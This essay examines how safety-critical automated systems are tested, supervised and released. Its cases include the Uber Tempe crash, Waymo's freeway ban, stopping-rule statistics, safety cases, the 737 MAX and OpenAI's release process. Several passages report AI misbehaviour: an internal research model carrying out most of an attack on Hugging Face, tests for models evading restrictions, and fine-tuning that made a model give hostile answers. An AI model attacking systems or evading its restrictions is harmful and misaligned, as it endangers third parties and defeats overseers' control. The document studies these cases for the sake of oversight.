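On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

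| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
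| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle directly ahead, could no longer steer around her, and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

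Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't able to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard car of the same model would avoid a dummy or slow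 down considerably.

Each of these design choices left the operator to handle any emergency, but she was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for five of the six seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

### Why the supervisor was a weak safeguard

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Test designers can learn more from Uber's part, because lapses of attention are predictable. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industry shows that the more reliable an automated system seems, the less attention people pay to it. The NTSB said of watching such a system for failures that "humans are very poor at this task".

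The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos.

A supervisor's loss of attention can cancel out an improvement in the system. Suppose a car needs its safety driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and the driver fails to do so one time in 20. That makes one unprevented failure per 200,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until the car needs an intervention only once every 100,000 miles. If the driver becomes less attentive and now misses half of them, the rate is still one unprevented failure per 200,000 miles.

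Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, after changing the frequency of its own radars. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problems. The restored braking is probably the most dependable change, because it works even when neither operator is watching the road.

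A team can also measure how well its supervisors respond to mistakes. On a closed track, it can have the car make a mistake at an unpredictable moment near the end of a long, uneventful shift and record how quickly the driver responds. A test in the first ten minutes would overstate how well the driver supervises over the whole shift.

### Waymo's freeways, opened and closed

Waymo expanded its operating domain to freeways in stages. In January 2025, only employees could ride in its cars on Los Angeles freeways, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* says Waymo gave employees and their guests freeway rides for more than a year before it accepted paying passengers. Public service began on 12 November 2025, first for riders who had signed up to try new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless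 Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

The cars then started to enter closed construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reports six cases in the Phoenix area in April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway rides. In June, it recalled the software on 3,871 cars, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). The cars had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. By 29 July, freeway rides were resuming (Holt, 2026).

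On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said that the incidents had recurred despite the restrictions and fixes that followed those in May. The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

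Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company described the episodes as largely isolated and is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

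Waymo could narrow the domain quickly because freeways were a separate part of it, and its cars could keep driving on city streets, where their crash record is good. Excluding only construction zones would have been harder, because a car can stay out of a closed zone only if it recognises the zone or has an accurate list of closures, and recognition was one of the things that had failed.

The staged opening limited how many people the fault could affect, but more than a year of employee rides had not led Waymo to fix it. With fewer riders, the cars also meet fewer unusual conditions. If one ride in 10,000 encounters a confusing closure, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 rides will encounter none. Choosing riders who like new features doesn't help, because the danger depends on the road rather than the rider.

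The incidents also came in clusters. Cars running the same software can easily make the same mistake at the same closure on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. A team that waits for several separate failures before it stops the trial may therefore see them all in one evening.

### Working out a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a limit, fixed in advance, at which a team halts a trial or release. Suppose a team accepts one harm per 10,000 uses and plans a trial of 20,000 uses. If that is the true rate, the trial should cause two harms on average, but by chance it might cause none or five, so the team decides to stop at six.

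If harms are independent, the chance of reaching at least six is:

P(6 or more) = 1 − Σ e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!, with k running from 0 to 5

Here m is the average number of harms in a trial of that length. At the accepted rate, m is 2 and the chance is 1.7%, so a safe system would seldom trigger the rule. If the system is three times as dangerous, m is 6 and the chance is 55%, so the rule would miss the increase nearly half the time.

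Other rules make different compromises:

| Rule | Chance of stopping at the accepted rate | Chance of stopping at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 uses, stop at 6 harms | 1.7% | 55% |
| 20,000 uses, stop at 4 harms | 14% | 85% |
| 50,000 uses, stop at 11 harms | 1.4% | 88% |

The second rule is better if a pause causes little disruption. A hospital can go back to its usual checks for a week while someone investigates, so a 14% chance of an unnecessary pause may be acceptable. The third rule performs well on both measures, but a dangerous system could harm up to ten people without triggering it.

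The effect of repeated checks depends on what the team does at each one. If the team keeps a running total and always stops at six, it can check after every use, and so stop a dangerous system sooner, without raising the 1.7%. The total never falls, so any trial that reaches six would also have at least six at the end.

Setting a separate limit for each check raises the false alarm rate. Suppose the team checks every 5,000 uses and stops if the total has reached three at the first check, four at the second, five at the third or six at the last. Each limit alone has less than a 2% chance of stopping a safe system, but together they have a 4.0% chance because the system has to pass all four. The chance of catching a tripled rate also rises, from 55% to 62%.

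The same thing happens if the team restarts the count after every 20,000 uses. Over ten such periods, a safe system has a 15% chance of triggering the rule at least once. A system with a tripled rate has an 80% chance of triggering it within two periods, but would harm about six people on average in each full period.

Stopping a trial early because of good results is more dangerous. If the team ends the trial as a success when the first 5,000 uses cause no harm, a system with a tripled rate of harm has a 22% chance of passing.

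Near misses can provide an earlier warning than harms. Suppose there are normally 50 near misses for every harm, so that the accepted harm rate corresponds to one near miss per 200 uses. The team would then expect ten near misses in 2,000 uses. Stopping at 18 gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time and catches a tripled rate more than 99% of the time, after a tenth as many uses. This works only if near misses and harms rise together and someone records the near misses, and a distracted safety driver may report very few.

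All these figures assume that harms are independent, but Waymo's clusters show that they may not be. A team should therefore add a second rule that halts the system after a single failure if every copy would probably make the same mistake in the same place. The team should also name a person who can order the halt without first being certain of the cause.

### The law on testing in public

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides two ways to test a high-risk system on people before it goes on sale. One is the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. A sandbox can include tests outside a sealed environment. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the deadline for setting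 them up from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox and has a starting date of 2 August 2026. It applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. The main conditions are these:

- The authority must approve a test plan. Unless national law says otherwise, 30 days without a reply counts as approval.
- The test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why.
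- Qualified people must oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
- Participants must give informed consent under Article 61, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, and may withdraw at any time.

A system that ranks patients can meet the third condition, because a nurse can put the queue back in order. A car could not meet it, because nobody can reverse a collision. However, cars and aircraft remain under their own approval laws, and trials of medical devices must follow the European rules on clinical investigations.

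California has a separate DMV permit for each stage of testing a driverless car:

| Permit | Who can take control | Use by the public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver in the driver's seat | The company may not charge passengers |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the car, though remote staff must have a link to it | The company may not charge passengers |
| Deployment | Nobody in the car | The public can use the cars |

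A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV's November order changed Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On freeways, that moved Waymo back to the first stage, in which a driver has to be in the car.

In April 2025, the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. By the zero-failure bound, 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that a car's injury rate is less than about 78 times the human rate, so the decision to remove the driver would have to be based mainly on other evidence.

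### People who never agreed to take part

Patients in device studies sign consent forms and Waymo passengers choose to get in, but the woman in Tempe had no such choice. Even if the AI Act's consent rule had applied to cars, it wouldn't have covered her, because it protects the participants in a test and not bystanders.

Developers can't ask everyone on a public road to consent to a test. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of the road in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. Learner drivers also endanger other road users without their consent, but a software fault can affect a whole fleet rather than one car, and the state tests learners before they drive alone. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving automated driving tests when Uber was testing in Tempe, so no public body had examined Uber's plan on behalf of road users.

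American medical research has a partial model for getting a community's permission. Researchers can sometimes study emergency treatments on patients who are unconscious and can't consent, but they must first consult the communities where the study will take place and publish their plans. A carmaker could do the same, and a city could then ask it to avoid school hours or particular streets. The comparison is imperfect because the treatment must offer the patient some prospect of benefit, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing directly from a test car passing by.

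Bystanders have a strong claim not to face more danger from a test than from ordinary traffic. A team can't use death counts to prove in advance that its test is that safe, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But it can keep the protection that people outside the car would have had without the test. Uber's test removed some of that protection, since the standard Volvo would probably have braked for the woman the test car killed.

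## Deciding on release, and testing again after a change

After supervised use, the hospital has results from a sealed test, a silent trial and one live ward, and somebody has to decide whether they justify using the alarm on every ward. They don't if the alarm has missed any release condition. If it has met them all, the decision-maker still has to judge whether the conditions covered every serious danger and whether one ward's results apply to the other wards.

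Requiring the alarm to pass every test protects well against releasing a bad one. Suppose there are five tests, each with a 5% chance of passing an alarm that misses that test's requirement. An alarm that misses even one requirement then has at most a 5% chance of release. But the rule can also reject a good alarm. If a good alarm has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 33% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the team has to plan each test so that a good alarm passes it 96% of the time, which takes more patients.

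### A safety case for the hospital alarm

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. The argument states a claim, explains why the evidence supports it, and answers rebuttals, which are reasons the claim might be false.

For the alarm, the main claim could be: "On this hospital's ordinary adult wards, with present staffing, the alarm will at least halve the ten deaths a year that late detection causes." The argument follows the hospital's safety calculation, with the added condition that the alarm and its connections work as they did in testing. Each part needs its own claim:

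| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rebuttal to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm catches at least 84% of deteriorating patients in time, with at most five false alerts per 100 patient-days | Sealed test and silent trial | Some "deteriorations" were planned moves to intensive care |
| Staff act on at least 90% of correct alerts | Records from the first ward | Nurses on that ward may be unusually keen |
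| Nurses are late to notice at most 40% of deteriorating patients who get no alert | A research nurse's checks on unflagged patients | Nurses may relax once the research nurse leaves |
| Staff get a warning if the data feed fails | Staging tests with the feed disconnected | The feed may keep sending old values and appear healthy |
| Every ward runs the build that the team tested | Matching hashes | Someone may have changed a setting stored outside the build |

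Clinicians can answer the first rebuttal by rereading the records, removing the planned moves and recalculating the sensitivity. If the team has no good answer to a rebuttal, it has to narrow the claim. For example, it might release the alarm only on wards where it has measured how nurses respond.

The table also shows where evidence is thin. Suppose staff on the first ward acted on 57 of 60 correct alerts in four months. That is 95%, but the lower confidence limit is 88%, so the hospital hasn't shown that the true figure is at least 90%. With a sensitivity of 84% and a response rate of 88%, the formula from the safety calculation gives 5.3 deaths a year instead of five. The hospital could reasonably accept that, but it should record that it accepted a weaker claim, because calling the condition "met" would make the next exception easier.

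### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who have to argue that their system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

A British accident supports her view. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been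 the best chance to prevent the accident.

He still wanted to keep the method, but proposed calling the document a "risk case" and shortening it so that people who operate the aircraft would read it. Another remedy is to appoint someone to argue against the safety case. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, a member of another team writes a dissent report on each safety case for training a model, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The dissenter looks for gaps and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply.

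A dissenting reviewer who works for the same managers as the team may go easy on colleagues. The team can check for this by planting faults in a practice safety case. If the reviewer finds only six of ten, the team knows to give that reviewer's approval little weight.

Direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is scarce. *Safety Cases*, an AISI paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that the method can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but lists open research questions about how to apply it to AI.

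### Who makes the decision

In all three of these fields, the company that wants to sell the system produces most of the evidence. They differ in who checks it and who can refuse:

| | Large aircraft in the US | Higher-risk medical devices in the US | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | FAA staff, and company engineers whom the FAA has authorised | FDA staff | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers |
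| Who can refuse | The FAA | The FDA | The developer's leadership |

A regulator's review can still be narrow. Many medical devices reach the American market by comparison with one already on sale. In its draft guidance, the FDA confirms that a device with AI can qualify by comparison with one without AI, if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

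The FAA authorises manufacturers' engineers to make some findings on its behalf because it has too few staff to examine every part of an airliner, and because those engineers usually know the design best. But they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators have studied the risks of this arrangement most closely in the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software at fault, MCAS, was conventional code with no learned component. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

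Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. The program needed signals from two kinds of sensor before it acted, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two signals. After these changes, a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after the Indonesian crash. An international panel of regulators reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function, so reviewers saw it only in separate parts.

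The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that 39% of those who answered a Boeing survey had perceived such pressure. The committee also criticised Boeing for withholding a 2012 simulator result in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, while federal guidance assumed four seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulations of an MCAS failure had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off in the cockpit, which made the pilots' task look easier than it was.

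Delegation explains only part of this. Some of the FAA's own staff knew that MCAS had changed, but nobody connected what they knew to the safety assessment. Ending delegation would have left the FAA with less expertise. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over whom it authorises, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and prohibited interference with the authorised engineers.

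A hospital could make a similar mistake without delegating anything. Suppose the alarm at first only pages a nurse, and a later version also orders antibiotics. The model is the same, but a false alert can now lead to an allergic reaction. Any change to what a system is allowed to do should therefore reopen the hazard analysis. Reviewers should get a current description of the whole function along with the list of edits.

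### How OpenAI decides

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the release process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Under this process, a model moves from research to use by staff, then to release, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

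The review before staff use addresses a danger that a check before public release would miss. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model could do serious harm while a company was training it or using it internally. The July attack on Hugging Face confirmed this. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, so a release review wouldn't have stopped it.

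Staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, employees' messages and OpenAI's source code. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, reviews the warnings that monitors raised during staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

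The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal advisory group to recommend safeguards. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A dangerous ability doesn't automatically prevent release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards.

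OpenAI has also begun to ask for safety arguments during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. OpenAI reports that senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the argument, a plan to pause the affected training takes effect. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them.

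A veto gives more power than the advisory group has under the 2025 framework, but everyone who holds one is an OpenAI executive. There is also evidence of pressure to meet deadlines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned executives about weak security months before the July attack. The executives told them that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

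Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, also question whether its staff can still object freely. One of them co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account gives one side of a dispute and is weak evidence about why they lost their jobs, but it is better evidence of a weakness in the design, because a dissent report depends on an employee who feels safe writing it.

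### Outside testing in the US and the UK

Outside testers could supply some of the missing independence, but no American or British agency has a role like the FDA's for AI models. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies can choose whether to take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't judge what a pass would mean.

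The American testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

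In the UK, AISI still tests models before release and publishes some results, such as those on Claude Mythos 5.2. Developers cooperate with the testing and decide what to do about the findings.

OpenAI has started bringing private assessors inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An assessor on site can examine monitoring systems that an outsider would not see, though OpenAI still controls access.

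Laws in California and the European Union add some public duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it meets them, covering risk assessment, reporting and incident response. These duties give regulators and the public more information, but the developer still decides whether to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) went further, proposing that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation.

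### Why a small retraining can have wide effects

A release decision applies to one version of a system. When a programmer corrects a rule in conventional code, engineers can usually trace which functions use it. Retraining a model, however, changes numbers that the model may use for every input. For example, in an alarm built from a sequence of decision trees, changing the first tree changes all the later ones.

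Training a language model further on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers. A team that repeated only its coding tests would not have found this change.

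Average results can hide such effects. Suppose the hospital runs an old and a new version of its alarm on the same 720 deteriorating patients:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All 720 patients | 634 caught (88%) | 640 caught (89%) |
| 60 patients with kidney failure | 51 caught (85%) | 36 caught (60%) |

The new version is slightly better overall and passes the 56% minimum for each group, but it would miss 15 more patients with kidney failure than the old version. The team therefore also needs a release condition that compares the two versions, such as a limit on how far sensitivity may fall in any group.

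Running both versions on the same patients also requires fewer patients. Suppose the new version catches 26 patients the old one missed and misses 20 the old one caught, so the two disagree on 6.4% of patients. If that rate holds and the versions are equally good, the team needs about 990 patients for an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than two percentage points worse. Testing each version on different patients would require about 3,300 per version.

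### Which tests to repeat

The cost of a test matters when deciding whether to repeat it. Running a retrained model on stored records takes minutes, so the team should repeat all those tests and compare the results case by case. It can be more selective with tests that take months:

| Change | What to repeat | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| A new paging address | Delivery tests in staging, and a second person's check of the setting | Every test of the model |
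| A different alert threshold | Sensitivity and false-alert tests, then a check of nurses' workload | Tests of the model's conversion to the target platform |
| Retraining with the same inputs | All tests of the model, tests on the target platform, and a silent trial | Tests of the paging connection |
| A new type of input | Everything listed for retraining, plus tests of the data feed and operating domain | Tests of the paging connection |
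| A move to another hospital | A silent trial and supervised use there | Checks that the build runs correctly on the same hardware |

The hospital may also need to retest the alarm when nobody has changed the alarm itself. If a laboratory changes its blood test, as happened during the CHARTwatch trial in Toronto, the model's input changes just as it would after a software edit.

If the hospital accepts any update that lowers sensitivity by at most one percentage point, six updates could lower it from 90% to 84%. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally approved.

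Reusing the sealed test set for every update gradually makes it less independent, so the team also needs fresh patients. The hospital has about 250 deteriorating patients every six months. If it keeps their records out of training, a version must catch about 220 of the 250 to show a sensitivity above 84%. A version with a true sensitivity of 90% would reach that count nearly nine times out of ten.

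### Keeping the old version ready

A rollback puts the previous version back into use. It helps only if the team notices the fault and the old version still works with the hospital's current data. After an update, the team could therefore keep the old version running silently alongside the new one for several weeks.

Running the old and new versions side by side would reveal missed patients much sooner. About ten patients deteriorate each week, so if the new version's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, it misses two more of them a week, which staff could easily put down to chance. With both versions running, the team can look at every patient whom only the old one flags. The hospital could also page a nurse when either version raises an alert, which would protect patients from new misses but produce more false alerts.

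The rollback package should contain the old build and the instructions that staff used with it. The team writes down in advance which results trigger a rollback under its stopping rule and who can order one at night. It also rehearses and times the switch in staging.

Restoring the old version doesn't by itself help patients the faulty version has already missed. With 50,000 patient-days a year, about 137 patients are on the wards at any moment. The old version can rescore all of them within minutes, and nurses can check anyone it newly flags. An agent that has sent messages or deleted files is harder to deal with, because restoring the old version doesn't undo those actions.

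### The FDA's change control plans

If a manufacturer had to wait for a new FDA review before every retraining, it might leave a known fault in place for months. A change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in final form in August, asks for three parts. For the hospital alarm, they might look like this:

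- **Description of modifications:** The supplier will retrain the model every six months on newer records. The inputs, the type of patient and the 24-hour prediction stay the same.
- **Modification protocol:** The supplier states how it will collect and separate the data, how it will retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will install the update and inform users. A version that fails any test stays out of use.
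- **Impact assessment:** The supplier weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. For example, retraining could reduce false alerts but make the alarm worse for a small group, so the protocol has to include a test for each group.

The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

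One example in the guidance is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen readings suggest instability. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. A version that does this and passes the agreed tests can go into use. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't add or advertise that function under the plan. Staff would use a prediction differently from an alarm about a current emergency, so the new function needs its own review.

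These plans delegate judgment to the manufacturer, which decides whether a change fits the description and whether it passed. The 737 MAX shows how that can fail when a function grows in steps that reviewers don't see together. A narrow description, such as "retrain on newer records with the same inputs", is good protection because it leaves little to interpret. A description like "improve performance" could cover almost anything.

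### Systems that learn in operation

EASA's March 2024 concept paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so it excludes systems that keep learning in use. EASA calls the paper a first set of objectives, so later rules could change this limit.

Proposed Issue 03 doesn't appear to remove the limit. In its announcement, EASA lists reinforcement learning among the additions but doesn't mention learning in operation. A developer can do reinforcement learning entirely in a simulator, then freeze the model and test it like any other.

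The FDA's approach is fairly close to aviation's. An aircraft manufacturer can also retrain a model and seek approval for the new version, and a medical device under a change control plan still has to pass its tests before an update takes effect. The FDA's guidance is more flexible because it allows software to carry out updates automatically if the plan describes them. Neither approach suits an alarm that adjusts itself after every patient, because the alarm would change again before anyone could finish testing it.
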